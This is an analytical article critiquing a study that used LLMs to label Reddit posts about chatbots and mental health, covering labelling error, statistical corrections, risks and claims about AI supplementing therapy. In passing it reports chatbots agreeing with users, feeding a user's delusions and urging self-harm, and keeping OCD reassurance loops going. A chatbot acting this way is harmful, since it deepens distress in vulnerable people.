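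In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often label errors change a study's conclusions. They had 18 models do 37 labelling tasks from published social science, then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts. Even with the best models, about 31% of the conclusions differed from those based on human labels. Missing a real difference was more common than finding a false one.

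Good scores didn't reliably prevent wrong conclusions. On one task, labels with an F1 of 0.93 (averaged so that common answers count for more) still led to wrong conclusions half the time. High agreement between human readers didn't predict reliable conclusions either. The risk was greatest for results near the threshold of statistical significance, so the Drexel study's largest associations are more reliable than any small difference between two uses of AI. But Baumann and colleagues also found false positives among highly significant results.

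### Correcting totals with hand-labelled posts

Researchers can use hand-labelled posts to estimate a model's errors and subtract them. *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026), a study of German tweets, had human agreement and model performance similar to Drexel's. Its two authors agreed on 74.6% of tweets, with a kappa of 0.57, and the LLM they chose had a macro F1 of 0.70. However, they labelled 1,000 tweets by hand, ten times as many as the Drexel researchers.

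The model classified 16.8% of nearly 18 million tweets as criticism. The hand-labelled sample showed that it was finding too little, by 4.3 percentage points, so the authors raised their estimate to 21.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from 18.7% to 23.4%. This method is called prediction-powered inference:

corrected share = model's share in all posts − (model's share − human share, both in the hand-labelled posts)

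The correction can differ between groups. For tweets from accounts that the authors hadn't assigned to the political left or right, it was 9.3 points instead of 4.3. In the Drexel study, a single correction might be right on average but wrong for companionship posts.

If Drexel's 100 posts matched the earlier example, in which people labelled 10 posts complementary and the model labelled 12, this method would subtract 2 points from the measured 9.3%, leaving 7.3%. But the model got eight posts wrong in that example (five false positives and three misses), and with only 100 posts, the 95% interval would run from about 2% to 13%, or from 90 to 660 complementary posts. The real errors may be smaller, but 100 posts are too few for any method to give a precise estimate.

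An alternative, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, takes the formula for the measured share and solves it for the true share. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimator becomes unstable when the model labels poorly. It also fails when there are few labelled examples. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one set of corrections rested on three labelled cases, and three of the four corrected shares came out below zero. Drexel's sample can be expected to contain about three "better" posts.

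In the simulations in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), a majority vote among several LLM judgements gave a biased total in every setting, because the judgements tended to contain the same mistakes. Prediction-powered inference was almost unbiased.

Labelling more posts by hand is the more promising remedy. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests having experts label 5–10% of the texts, which for the Drexel study would be about 260 to 510 posts, compared with the 100 (2%) it labelled by hand. Even with more labels, this remedy has a drawback. Baumann and colleagues found that corrections of this type reduced false positives but could increase the share of real differences that researchers miss by up to 60 percentage points.

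With a purely random sample, readers would also spend most of their time on posts that never mention therapy. Yue and Vance instead sample more of the texts that matter most to the result, then correct for the uneven sampling. The Drexel researchers could read all 478 posts labelled complementary and a few hundred random posts from the rest. Reading the 478 would take one person about 24 hours at three minutes each. The researchers would then know how many of those labels were right and would only have to estimate how many complementary posts the model missed.

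Outsiders could attempt the same check using the post identifiers that Aghakhani and Rezapour released, but only on posts still online. If people are more likely to delete posts they are ashamed of, such as those about depending on a chatbot, the labelling errors found in the remaining posts would be unrepresentative.

Labelling posts by hand can't fix a vague definition. In a simulation in *What is a protest anyway?* (2025), an incomplete set of labelling instructions biased the results even as the model's own error rate approached zero. Suppose a woman writes that ChatGPT is a good complement to therapy and that she hopes to afford a therapist next year. Two readers and a model could all agree on the label "complementary" even though she is using ChatGPT without a therapist.

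## What people used chatbots for and what risks they reported

The study's findings about what people used chatbots for and what worried them come from free-form phrases that the models wrote. The researchers published no accuracy scores for those phrases.

### Fourteen purposes

An LLM grouped the phrases about purpose by looking for themes and merging phrases with similar meanings. "ADHD task planning" and "social skills coaching", for example, both went under functional support. The researchers call this thematic analysis, which people traditionally do themselves by reading the texts, tagging passages and sorting the tags into themes.

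The analysis produced 14 categories, eight of which account for about 80% of posts. The examples below illustrate the study's definitions and are not posts from the sample.

| Purpose | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 18.0% | A man tells ChatGPT about his father's funeral and hopes for a kind reply |
| Functional support | 12.6% | A woman with ADHD asks it to split her tax return into small steps |
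| Psychoeducation | 11.7% | Someone asks what a panic attack does to the body |
| Companionship | 9.4% | A student in a new city chats with the same character every evening |
| Reassurance seeking | 7.6% | A driver asks for the fifth time whether she could have hit a cyclist |
| Symptom assessment | 7.3% | A man lists his sleepless nights and spending sprees and asks if he is manic |
| Venting | 6.7% | A nurse types out everything she hates about her manager and wants no advice |
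| Self-exploration | 6.5% | A woman asks the chatbot to question her about why she avoids her sister |

The other six are crisis support, recovery support, clinical support, therapy adjunct, sexual roleplay and writing support.

The model gave each post a single purpose, although people often have several. If the nurse also wanted sympathy and had nobody else to talk to that evening, her post could count as venting, emotional support or companionship. The combined share of those three, 34%, is therefore more reliable than their individual shares, because mistaking one for another doesn't change the total. Functional support, psychoeducation and symptom assessment together make up 32%, so posts about wanting someone to talk to were about as common as posts about wanting practical help or information.

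These are also purposes people wrote about, which the writers of the exploratory posts had not necessarily acted on.

The mix of boards also affects the shares. The researchers link functional support to ADHD and autism, but the paper has conflicting post counts for those boards. r/ADHD and r/autism have more than 900 posts combined in the text, but 50 and 158 in the table. The table's entries for all 47 boards add up to only 4,120 posts, about 1,000 short of the sample, so at least one entry is probably wrong. The two boards may account for much of the functional support if the text is right. But if the table is right, all four boards for neurodevelopmental conditions supplied 367 posts, so at least 270 of the roughly 650 posts about functional support came from other boards.

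### Which uses people liked

The researchers counted 1,782 posts that were positive about AI, 1,120 that were negative and 2,198 that were neutral. Of the posts that weren't neutral, 61% were positive. The neutral group may include posts expressing strong but mixed feelings, because "mixed" was not an option. For example, a woman might write that ChatGPT got her through a terrible month but that she now can't stop using it, and neither "positive" nor "negative" would fit her post very well.

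Posts about recovery support, self-exploration, functional support and emotional support were more often positive. Posts about sexual roleplay, reassurance seeking and companionship were more negative, and their writers often described guilt, worse symptoms or emotional dependence.

This may be because the better-liked uses tend to have an end. Once the woman with ADHD has her list of steps, she can close ChatGPT and start on her tax return. Loneliness and doubt come back, so the person returns to the chatbot. Emotional support doesn't fit this explanation, though, since the need for comfort also comes back.

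Practical help can become a problem as well. *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) describes a woman in her mid-20s with generalized anxiety disorder and depression who had always done well socially, at university and at work. She came to rely on ChatGPT to write emails, interpret social situations and make decisions, and grew increasingly uncomfortable doing these things alone. In the Drexel study, a post about one of those emails would probably have counted as functional or writing support. A single case can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that the type of task is a poor guide to whether someone is using a chatbot safely.

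### What counts as mentioning a risk

The researchers counted 2,637 posts (51%) that made any mention of "limitations, harm, or risk" in using AI for mental health. Their 16 risk categories include self-harm and worsening psychosis, but also subscription costs, environmental impact, poor memory and the observation that AI is not perfect. A post that praised ChatGPT but complained about its price would therefore count toward the 51%.

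Mentioning a risk is also different from having suffered harm. The following sentences would all count:

- "I talk to it six hours a day and can't stop."
- "I haven't tried it because I'm afraid I'd get hooked."
- "Be careful, my brother got hooked."
- "I know it's not a therapist, but it helped me."

Only the first writer reports being harmed. The fourth is happy with the chatbot, but the study lists the phrase "not a therapist" as an example of "therapy boundary confusion". Warnings like the third seem to be common on at least one popular OCD board, where Barkhuff (2026) read 100 posts about AI for *Reassurance Robots*. Many of the posts outside her two main groups were warnings to other members, including one titled "STOP USING CHATGPT FOR REASSURANCE".

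The count can also miss harm that posters don't mention. If a man cheerfully describes asking a chatbot what to eat, what to wear and whether to ring his mother, he hasn't reported a risk, though a reader might worry about him.

### How common each risk was

The most common type was addiction and dependence, at 14.1%, followed by symptom escalation (11.7%), misinformation and error (9.6%) and privacy (9.4%). The paper doesn't say whether these are shares of all posts or only of the posts that mention a risk, and the difference is large:

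| Risk | Posts, if a share of all 5,126 | Posts, if a share of the 2,637 mentioning a risk |
|---|---|---|
| Addiction and dependence | 723 | 372 |
| Symptom escalation | 600 | 309 |
| Misinformation and error | 492 | 253 |
| Privacy and data | 482 | 248 |

If each post has only one type of risk, the percentages seem more likely to be shares of the posts that reported a risk than of all posts. The four leading types add up to 44.8%. If that were a share of all posts, the other 12 types would make up less than 7% of posts and average 28 posts each, while the fourth type would have 482. If it were a share of the posts that reported a risk, the other 12 would average about 120 posts each, a much less abrupt drop. This argument fails if a post can have several types, because the shares could then add up to more than the 51% of posts that reported a risk. The percentages might even be shares of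 all the risks mentioned, not of posts.

Drexel University said that "many" users feared addiction or emotional dependence. For now, the evidence for this is somewhere between one in 14 and one in seven posts, and both figures include posts by people who were warning others or had not used AI at all. Either share could reasonably be called many, but neither is close to a majority. Counting the risk labels in the dataset that Aghakhani and Rezapour released may settle which share is right.

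The low shares don't mean that other posters were unconcerned, because nobody asked them about risks. *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%* (Newton, 2026) reported a British Psychological Society poll of 197 psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists, in which 87% said they were worried about AI giving inaccurate information. The corresponding figure in the Drexel study is 9.6%. Practitioners may well worry more about errors than users do, but ticking a box in a poll is also far easier than mentioning the problem unprompted in a post about a bad night.

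### Which risks went with which uses

The risks people mentioned varied with what they used AI for. Companionship was most strongly associated with addiction and dependence, symptom assessment with misinformation, and clinical support with privacy.

These pairings make sense. Someone who talks to a character for company every evening has a reason to notice when evenings without it become difficult, though posts like these can't show whether the chatbot causes the dependence. Someone who asks whether his sleepless nights mean mania may not be able to recognise a wrong answer. *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality* notes that LLMs can leave out relevant advice, sound more confident than they should and answer the same question differently each time. It also stresses that nobody has yet shown that LLMs cause cyberchondria, the anxiety that builds as a person keeps looking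 up symptoms online.

The link between clinical support (paperwork such as session transcripts) and privacy concerns probably comes partly from therapists. The 148 posts from their subreddit, r/therapists, could account for a good part of the privacy total. Clients might raise the same concern when their therapist wants to use a transcription tool.

Symptom escalation ranges from dwelling on a worry to psychosis. The person whose delusions Character.AI fed during psychotic episodes also writes that the bot told them to hurt and isolate themselves, and that they didn't know how to stop. The Anxiety and Depression Association of America (ADAA) warns clinicians that a chatbot can keep elaborating on a line of thought without recognising that it is deepening someone's delusion. The ADAA says that continuing the conversation in this way can also support rumination, which is going over the same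 distressing thoughts repeatedly.

Some of the pairings of purpose and risk arise partly because the labels overlap. The study found that "reassurance loops" were concentrated in posts about reassurance seeking, which is to be expected, since a sentence like "I keep asking ChatGPT whether I'm ill and it makes me worse" describes both the purpose and the risk.

Child safety was a less common risk, but it appeared disproportionately in posts about sexual roleplay. Some of these posts may be evidence of abuse, while others may express obsessive fears. One of Barkhuff's posters, for example, had obsessive fears that a minor might be reading the sexual chats they had with a bot. People with OCD often have intrusive fears of having done something terrible, and 392 of the Drexel posts came from r/OCD. Such a fear could get the same risk label as a report of something that happened.

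The same applies to privacy, which Barkhuff found was a common obsession. One person had been using ChatGPT to confess, then panicked on realising that the conversations weren't private. Companies do store conversations, so the risk in that case is real, but OCD may determine how much distress it causes.

### The reassurance loop

Asking for reassurance is normal and often helps. Karr (2026), a psychologist who specialises in OCD and anxiety, writes that comfort from a friend or an expert can reduce distress and help a person move on. But in OCD and health anxiety, the relief doesn't last, and the person has to ask again.

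For *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, Halldorsson and Salkovskis (2017) interviewed 10 people with OCD and 10 with health anxiety about this pattern, for about 90 minutes each. Their accounts let us follow the loop step by step. Suppose the driver in the table feels a bump on her way home.

The loop starts with a trigger. The interviewees with OCD mostly named doubts, contamination or intrusive thoughts, which were often violent. Those with health anxiety named thoughts about illness and physical sensations such as chest pain. The driver's trigger is a bump, probably from a pothole, that she takes as a sign that she may have hit a cyclist.

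She then asks her husband whether she could have hit someone without noticing. Eight people in each group sought reassurance every day and found it hard or impossible to resist. Most asked direct questions, but some disguised them. One woman who was unsure whether she had turned off a tap would pretend something was wrong with it so someone else would come and look. That person would be the last to have seen the tap, so any flood would not be the woman's fault.

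Her husband says she would certainly have noticed, and she feels better. All 10 people with OCD said reassurance typically brought relief, compared with half of those with health anxiety.

The driver soon begins to doubt again, perhaps because her husband wasn't in the car and may only have been trying to be kind, so she repeats her question. One interviewee with health anxiety described leaving the doctor's consulting room and immediately thinking of something else she should have asked.

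The relief makes her more likely to ask next time. Haciomeroglu (2020), in *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder*, explains that reassurance reduces anxiety only temporarily and, in the long run, prevents people from finding out that what they fear doesn't happen. If the driver didn't ask, the evening would pass without the police at the door, and she would learn that she could stand not knowing. When she asks, she can credit her husband's answer for getting her through the evening.

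Exposure and response prevention, the standard psychological treatment for OCD, reverses this. The driver would deliberately drive along a bumpy road and then not ask anyone about it. As a smaller step, Karr has clients set a timer when they feel the urge to ask, waiting five minutes at first and gradually longer.

### Why a chatbot may keep the loop going

Other people get tired of answering. The driver's husband may sigh at the fourth question and refuse to answer the sixth, which is unpleasant for her but leaves her with the uncertainty she needs to learn from. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) calls this quality of a person's surroundings "therapeutic friction". In the paper's account, it depends on how quickly an answer comes, how fully it settles the doubt, how closely it fits the particular fear, how hard it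 is to get and how often the person can get it.

ChatGPT offers little friction on any of these. It answers within seconds, even at three in the morning. The driver can add that it was raining, the radio was on and the bump was on the left, and keep asking until the reply covers exactly what she fears. LLMs also tend to agree with the user. If she seems convinced that a driver could hit someone without noticing, the model may list ways that could happen.

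Chatbots may also appeal because, in the interviews, people in both groups wanted whoever reassured them to sound confident and to have considered the question carefully. An LLM's reply usually repeats the details of the question and rarely sounds bored. But a chatbot can't provide everything they wanted. People with health anxiety wanted scans and blood tests, and seven of the 10 with OCD wanted to share responsibility with someone else, for example by having that person be the last to see the bathroom tap.

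Some of the 100 posts Barkhuff studied show the loop with a chatbot. In 31 of them, people described compulsions involving AI, which she divided into seeking reassurance, confessing and asking it to make decisions. One poster said that using ChatGPT felt like an addiction, and that Google had also reassured them but in less detail. The AI answers that now appear above search results gave others reassurance they hadn't looked for. But one poster insisted that asking AI always got them out of an OCD spiral.

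Some posters used a chatbot to avoid burdening their families and friends. One wrote that they had stopped bothering their friends and were sending the same thoughts to ChatGPT instead, so their friends probably thought they were getting better. This person may not have been seeking more reassurance than before, but people who could object no longer saw it.

These posts are useful for describing the problem but not for measuring how common it is. Barkhuff analyzed them alone, and she took the ones that Reddit's search ranked as most relevant. She doesn't name the subreddit. If it was r/OCD, some of the posts may also be in the Drexel sample.

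Chatbots don't always go along with repeated requests for reassurance. One of Barkhuff's posters said ChatGPT had stopped answering their reassurance questions, while another said it had encouraged their compulsions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real conversations with AI, describes people asking variations of the same question over 10 to more than 200 exchanges. The AI often told them they were seeking reassurance, and they often agreed but kept asking.

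Pointing out the pattern was evidently not enough for these users, and refusing to answer might not work either. Most of the people Halldorsson and Salkovskis interviewed kept asking or went to someone else when they were refused reassurance, and a person refused by one chatbot can open another.

No one yet knows whether chatbots make OCD worse. Zaboski and colleagues present their account as a set of hypotheses and say no study has tested whether reassurance from AI interferes with what people learn from exposure. They also point out that a relative who instantly answered every question with complete certainty would do the same damage.

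Halldorsson and Salkovskis distinguish reassurance, such as "You didn't hit anyone," from support, such as "That sounds frightening, shall we get through this evening together?" Support helps someone cope with distress without settling whether the danger is real, and a chatbot could be designed to offer it. But seven of the 10 people with health anxiety couldn't recall seeking support for their anxiety, and five of those seven couldn't tell it apart from reassurance even after the interviewer explained the difference.

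If patients can't distinguish emotional support from reassurance seeking in an interview with a psychologist, it will be hard for an LLM to do so from a Reddit post. Some of the 18% of posts about "emotional support" may therefore describe reassurance seeking, even when the poster was pleased with the chatbot's answer. People who post soon after a comforting answer are likely to be grateful because their doubt hasn't come back yet.

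### Ashamed of being helped

The researchers found that many people felt guilty or ashamed about turning to AI, even when they said it had helped. They called using it "pathetic", "embarrassing" or "wrong". One wrote, "I know it's just an AI, but I have a safe place to talk".

The paper doesn't report how many posts expressed such feelings. "Stigma and shame" is one of the less common risk categories, which seems to conflict with "many", but a person who calls herself pathetic for talking to ChatGPT isn't necessarily describing a risk of using it. Her post might also be classified as negative only because of that remark. The researchers say mixed feelings often reflected discomfort with relying on AI rather than dissatisfaction with its replies. So some of the negative sentiment about companionship and reassurance seeking may be embarrassment about using a chatbot that did what the person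 wanted.

People felt some of this shame before chatbots existed. Among the 53 people with OCD in Haciomeroglu's study, those who sought reassurance more intensely felt more guilt, and one of Halldorsson and Salkovskis's interviewees was embarrassed even while asking for reassurance. A person who asks ChatGPT whether an intrusive thought makes him a monster may be ashamed of the thought, of having to ask, and of asking a machine.

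Shame may also lead people to use a chatbot in the first place. Karr cites a 2025 study suggesting that people tend to seek reassurance from others when they want emotional support, and online when they feel ashamed or fear judgment. A chatbot spares them the embarrassment of asking a person, but Zaboski and colleagues warn that patients may be too ashamed to tell their therapists they use one, and that standard intake questionnaires don't cover it. A therapist could then spend months helping the driver stop questioning her husband without learning that she now asks ChatGPT instead.

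## Whether the posts show AI supplementing therapy

The driver who asks ChatGPT about the cyclist without telling her therapist is using it as a supplement to therapy, even if it undoes some of the therapist's work. Drexel University's claim that most users see chatbots as supplements to therapy, not substitutes, is therefore about how people use AI alongside therapy. It could be true even if the combination did many of them no good.

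The comparison to therapy is the label that bears most directly on the claim, and it was one of the two least accurate labels in the study. The announcement omits the totals for this label, and the paper contains two conflicting sets of them.

### Two versions of the same count

In the main text, the researchers count 639 posts that describe AI as worse than therapy, 163 that describe it as better and 478 that describe it as complementary. In an appendix table they give percentages instead: 83.5% of posts make no comparison, 9.6% are complementary and 3.5% are "better". The table lists only the three most common answers, which leaves about 3.4% for "worse". Here are both versions, with the appendix percentages converted into approximate numbers of posts:

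| Answer | Posts (main text) | Share of comparisons (main text) | Posts (appendix) | Share of comparisons (appendix) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 639 | 50% | about 174 | 21% |
| Better | 163 | 13% | about 179 | 21% |
| Complementary | 478 | 37% | about 492 | 58% |
| No comparison | 3,846 | – | about 4,280 | – |

Right after giving the main-text counts, the researchers write that AI was "most often framed as complementary". That follows from the appendix table but not from the main-text counts, in which "worse" leads by 161 posts.

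The main text and the appendix give nearly the same figures for "better" and "complementary". Almost all of the discrepancy comes from about 465 posts that are counted as "worse" in the main text and apparently as making no comparison in the appendix. Some posts could be read either way. If someone wrote "I know it's not a therapist, but it got me through the night", one reader might take this as a judgement that AI is worse, and another might see only a disclaimer.

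The appendix table closely matches the main text on other labels, so it doesn't seem to be generally unreliable. For example, the share of posts that mention a risk is 51.7% in the table and 51.4% when calculated from the count in the text. The figures for negative sentiment are 22.0% and 21.8%, and the share of posts expressing an intention to keep using AI is 13.7% in both.

A typing error in the 639 would explain the conflict, or the two versions may come from different models. The researchers divided the other labels between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro but don't say which they used for the comparison to therapy, on which the two models scored almost the same. This is only a guess, but if it's right, switching between models with nearly equal scores changed the number of "worse" posts almost fourfold.

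The preprint does not reconcile the two versions. The dataset that Aghakhani and Rezapour released includes the comparison labels, so counting the values in a single column should show which version matches the labels. To find out which version is closer to what people wrote, someone would have to read a sample of the disputed posts.

### Complementary for most uses, but perhaps not in most comparisons

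The researchers may have meant that "complementary" was the most common answer for most purposes, such as planning or self-exploration, but not in total. That reading fits the main-text counts. It also matches Drexel University's description, which says that more users framed AI as complementary than as better or worse "for nearly all use cases".

Both statements can be true at once. Suppose a study covers three purposes:

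| Purpose | Complementary | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 10 | 5 |
| Self-exploration | 10 | 5 |
| Crisis support | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 20 | 40 |

More posts describe AI as "complementary" to therapy than as "worse" for two of the three purposes. Overall, though, "worse" outnumbers "complementary" by two to one, because so many of the unfavourable posts are about crises.

For the Drexel study, this would require a rather extreme pattern. The researchers name two purposes for which people more often judged AI worse, crisis support and reassurance seeking. If "complementary" led for the other 12 purposes, the whole surplus of "worse" posts must come from these two. Reassurance seeking has about 390 posts, and crisis support has fewer than about 335, since it isn't among the eight most common purposes. If "complementary" led by a modest total of 100 posts across the other 12 purposes, at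 least 261 of the 725 or so posts about crises and reassurance would have to describe AI as worse than therapy. That is more than a third, compared with one in eight posts overall.

This is possible, since people in a crisis have good reason to want a human being. But the appendix percentages account for the pattern without any such concentration, and they also fit the sentence about AI being "most often" complementary, so they seem more likely to be correct. They are also more favorable to the university's claim, so it makes sense to ask whether the claim holds up even if they are correct.

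### Most posts make no comparison

Even in the appendix version, fewer than one post in ten presents AI as complementary to therapy. The researchers found fewer than 500 such posts, while a majority of the sample would be 2,564. The 58% in the table is a share of only the posts that compare AI with therapy, which make up about one-sixth of the sample.

The other writers may well agree that AI is a supplement, and if about half of them did, "most" would be correct. But their posts contain no evidence of this that would show up in the label, and they probably differ from the writers who compared AI with therapy. Someone who has never seen a therapist has less to compare a chatbot with, can praise ChatGPT at length without mentioning therapy, and can't be using it as a supplement to therapy. Assuming that the majority who made no comparison resemble those who did could therefore exaggerate how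 many people use AI alongside therapy.

Some people's chatbot use neither supplements nor replaces therapy. Data & Society found that some users described theirs as a kind of mindful journaling or emotional processing, not as therapy. Much of what the Drexel researchers call functional support doesn't fit either description. When the woman with ADHD asks ChatGPT to split up her tax return, she is using it like a to-do list or a patient friend. Whether she has a therapist would make little difference to how she uses it.

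Some of the complementary posts may also come from people who haven't used a chatbot, because the sample includes exploratory posts. Someone who writes "Would ChatGPT be a good addition to my therapy?" could get the label "complementary" without having tried it.

The announcement's statement about use cases is much narrower than its opening line. According to that statement, "complementary" was more common than either of the other two answers, which could be true if 40% of the people who made a comparison chose it and the rest split evenly. The claim about "most users" leaves out the condition that people made a comparison and treats the largest group as a majority.

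### A judgement of quality and a description of a role

Even with more accurate labelling, the categories would be a problem because "better" and "worse" are judgements of quality, whereas "complementary" describes a role. The researchers treated the three as alternatives, and the model could give each post only one.

People can easily hold a view about quality and a view about role at the same time. These invented posts show how the label and the actual use can come apart:

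| What the person writes | Likely label | How they use AI |
|---|---|---|
| "It's nowhere near as good as my therapist, who I see on Mondays, but it's there on Thursdays." | Worse | Supplement |
| "It's a poor stand-in for therapy, but the waiting list is eight months." | Worse | Substitute |
| "It explained my breathing exercises better than my therapist did, so now I can do them." | Better | Supplement |
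| "I stopped going to therapy because ChatGPT listens better." | Better | Substitute |
| "I bring what I wrote in ChatGPT to my next session." | Complementary | Supplement |
| "AI and therapy would go well together, if I could pay for the therapy." | Complementary | Substitute |

Each of the three labels occurs both among people who use AI alongside a therapist and among people who use it instead of one, so even if every label were correct, counting them wouldn't show how many people are in each group. The Thursday user could also get the label "complementary", because the post supports both answers.

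People who use AI as a worse substitute for therapy matter most to this question. If a woman relies on ChatGPT because she can't afford a therapist, counting her post as "worse" may be accurate, but it hides that she is going without therapy. Data & Society describes people who turn to bots because they can't afford therapy, can't get it or don't trust it.

Shekhar and Mitonga-Monga (2026), in *A bridge, not a destination*, found a similar attitude in 7,949 comments on ten YouTube videos about AI and mental health. One of their five themes was AI as a bridge where human care is absent. They attribute its appeal to benefits such as constant availability and anonymity, and point out that people can value these without thinking AI is as good as human care. Their evidence is limited too, because the commenters were viewers who may never have used a chatbot for support, and one video's title,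 "Can AI Replace Therapists?", was likely to draw opinions on replacement. Still, people may rely on AI because human care is missing rather than because of how the two compare, and their account explains this in a way the Drexel labels can't.

The study's other labels don't separate supplementing therapy from replacing it either. The researchers define "therapy adjunct", one of the 14 purposes, as AI used alongside formal therapy or as a substitute for it, although the word "adjunct" suggests only the first. The examples for "therapy boundary confusion", one of the 16 risk categories, include both "replacing therapist" and "not a therapist", so the category combines people who describe replacement with people who reject the idea.

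The sample post "Free Counselling" recommends ChatGPT to people with no money for therapy. It clearly presents AI as a substitute, though the writer might have a therapist. The researchers print ten labels for the post, and none is a comparison to therapy. The model probably labelled that comparison "not mentioned", in which case even this clear example adds nothing to the comparison counts in either version.

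The prompt given to the model includes a label for motivation, defined as "Why is the user turning to AI instead of alternatives?" Answers such as "can't afford therapy" or "therapist only available monthly" would be much better evidence about substitution than a rating of quality. However, the researchers report no totals for this label, and Aghakhani and Rezapour don't mention motivation when they list what the dataset's labels cover.

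A better test would record separately whether each post's writer currently has a therapist and what the writer thinks of AI compared with therapy. At three minutes a post, a reader could do this for 300 randomly chosen experiential posts in about 15 hours, which would give each share to within about six percentage points. Many posts wouldn't reveal whether the writer has a therapist, and these might be the largest group, but their share would be known. Surveys can ask people directly. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) describes one that did, with more than 24,000 students in England. Nearly all the students who used chatbots for mental health support also got help elsewhere.

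### The case for the researchers' reading

Rezapour's wording is more careful than the announcement's opening line, because she said only that few people were using AI as a replacement, not that most were using it as a supplement. If "replacement" means that people have tried or considered both and prefer the AI, her statement fits the counts, since only about 3% of posts describe AI as better than therapy, whichever version one uses. The researchers add that these posts typically reflected barriers to getting professional care, so some of the writers may have settled for AI rather than preferred it.

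The pattern across purposes also supports her position. People most often called AI complementary when they used it for functional support, self-exploration and recovery support, which are plausible additions to therapy. For example, a man who has stopped drinking may see a counsellor once a week and want to go over his reasons for staying sober on the other six days. Crisis support and reassurance seeking drew more unfavourable comparisons. One wouldn't expect such a sensible pattern if the labels were random.

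The researchers develop this into the idea of AI as "between-session mental health infrastructure". A client typically spends an hour a week with a therapist, and much of the work happens outside that hour. The man who dreads phone calls has to make them when his therapist is unavailable. A chatbot could remind him to write down what he fears, or help him compare it afterwards with what happened. On this view, researchers should ask whether AI is reliable, keeps to suitable limits and supports the work people do by themselves, rather than whether it will replace therapists.

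As a proposal for what AI could be useful for, this is sensible. As a description of the people in the sample, it assumes that they have sessions for AI to come between. In the same passage, the researchers count AI as complementary even when human care is unavailable or inaccessible, as Rezapour did in the announcement. That covers people in very different positions:

- A woman with a therapist has a panic attack at three in the morning, when he is asleep.
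- A man sees a therapist once a month and feels that he needs more.
- A student is seven months from the top of a waiting list.
- A cleaner has no insurance and has never had a therapist.

The woman and the man are supplementing therapy, while the student and the cleaner are using AI as a substitute. All four uses are "complementary" if the word means only that AI fills a gap in the supply of human care, but that definition would also cover every user in a country with no therapists.

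The choice of purposes in that passage also makes the case for AI as a supplement look a little stronger than it is. The researchers say people rated functional support, self-exploration and psychoeducation more positively because these tasks suit a supporting role. But in their results, the better-liked purposes also included emotional support, the most common purpose, and did not include psychoeducation. Comfort is one of the main things people hope for from a therapist or a friend, so the fact that they liked getting it from a chatbot is as consistent with AI replacing therapy as with AI adding to it.

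Few posts, relatively speaking, were labeled "therapy adjunct", a purpose whose examples include between-session support. This is weaker evidence against the researchers' claim than it may seem, because the study assigned each post only one purpose. A post by someone who used ChatGPT between therapy sessions to plan her week would probably be counted under functional support.

The researchers had good reason to be wary of the word "substitute". In their ethics statement, they warn that others could misuse the findings to justify offering AI in place of professional care, and they say that these systems are not substitutes for trained clinicians. That is a reasonable judgement about what AI is fit for, but it doesn't tell us whether people use it as a substitute anyway. If many do so because they have no choice, downplaying this won't protect them.

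### What the posts do support

Some findings hold despite the conflict between the two versions. About one post in ten presents AI as complementary to therapy and about one in 30 presents it as better, a ratio of nearly three to one. Few people wrote that a chatbot had been better than every therapist they'd seen, which is informative because a mental health board would be a natural place to say so.

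How many people thought AI was worse is uncertain, since the answer is either one post in eight or one in 30.

The differences between purposes are less exact but probably more useful. People tended to describe AI as an addition to therapy when they used it to organise their lives, think about themselves or stay in recovery. They were more likely to call it worse than therapy when they wanted help in a crisis or reassurance, and they complained that its replies were ineffective, unsafe or inappropriate. A therapist may be hard to reach in a crisis, so some of these people were probably relying on a chatbot they already thought was the wrong thing to use.

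## What other studies show about AI alongside or instead of therapy

A survey of 1,500 US adults aged 18 to 24, published in *JAMA Network Open* in November 2026, found that 34% had used a chatbot for mental health support at some point. Recent users were more likely than other respondents to talk to friends and family, but no more likely to seek professional help.

This supports Drexel University's claim only in part. Chatbots don't seem to have replaced these people's friends, but people need a therapist to use chatbots as a supplement to therapy, and recent users were no more likely to have looked for one. The result also doesn't show that chatbots encourage people to open up. A student going through a break-up, for example, may talk to both ChatGPT and her sister that week because of the break-up itself.

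### Whom else young AI users turn to

Between February and May 2025, students at schools and colleges in England, mainly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool, took a survey during the school day. One question listed sources of mental health support, from websites to specialist services, and asked which ones they had used in the past year. Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues (2026), in *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents*, report that 662 of the 24,132 students who reached this question (2.7%) had used an AI platform such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. The researchers then sorted the 662 by the most formal other support each had used:

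| Most formal support besides AI | Students | Share of AI users |
|---|---|---|
| Health or social care services | 305 | 46% |
| School, community, friends or family | 248 | 37% |
| Other online sources only | 57 | 9% |
| None | 52 | 8% |

The paper gives the top and bottom numbers. The middle two follow from its statement that 16.5% of the AI users relied on online sources alone.

Okechukwu and colleagues conclude that AI was a supplement and not a substitute, because 92% had used some other support. But that support didn't have to be therapy. It could be just a conversation with a parent or a website. If only health or social care services count, the share falls to 46%. Even that may be too high for therapy, because those services employ many people who aren't therapists. It would also include a student who first tried ChatGPT after their sessions with a psychologist had ended.

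Only 52 of the 662 students who had used AI had used no other kind of help. Dolan notes that in the 2023 round of the same survey, 27% of students had received any mental health support in the past year, and more than half of those had combined several sources. AI users may be students who look for help wherever they can find it.

The students who used AI also had more reason to seek support. With other characteristics held constant, the odds of using AI for support were about 2.2 times as high for trans and gender-diverse students, and 1.6 times as high for students who often felt lonely. The odds also rose with symptoms of depression and anxiety. Of the AI users who answered a question about how much support they got, 63% had wanted more. Okechukwu and colleagues suggest that AI may be meeting some of this need, but not all of it.

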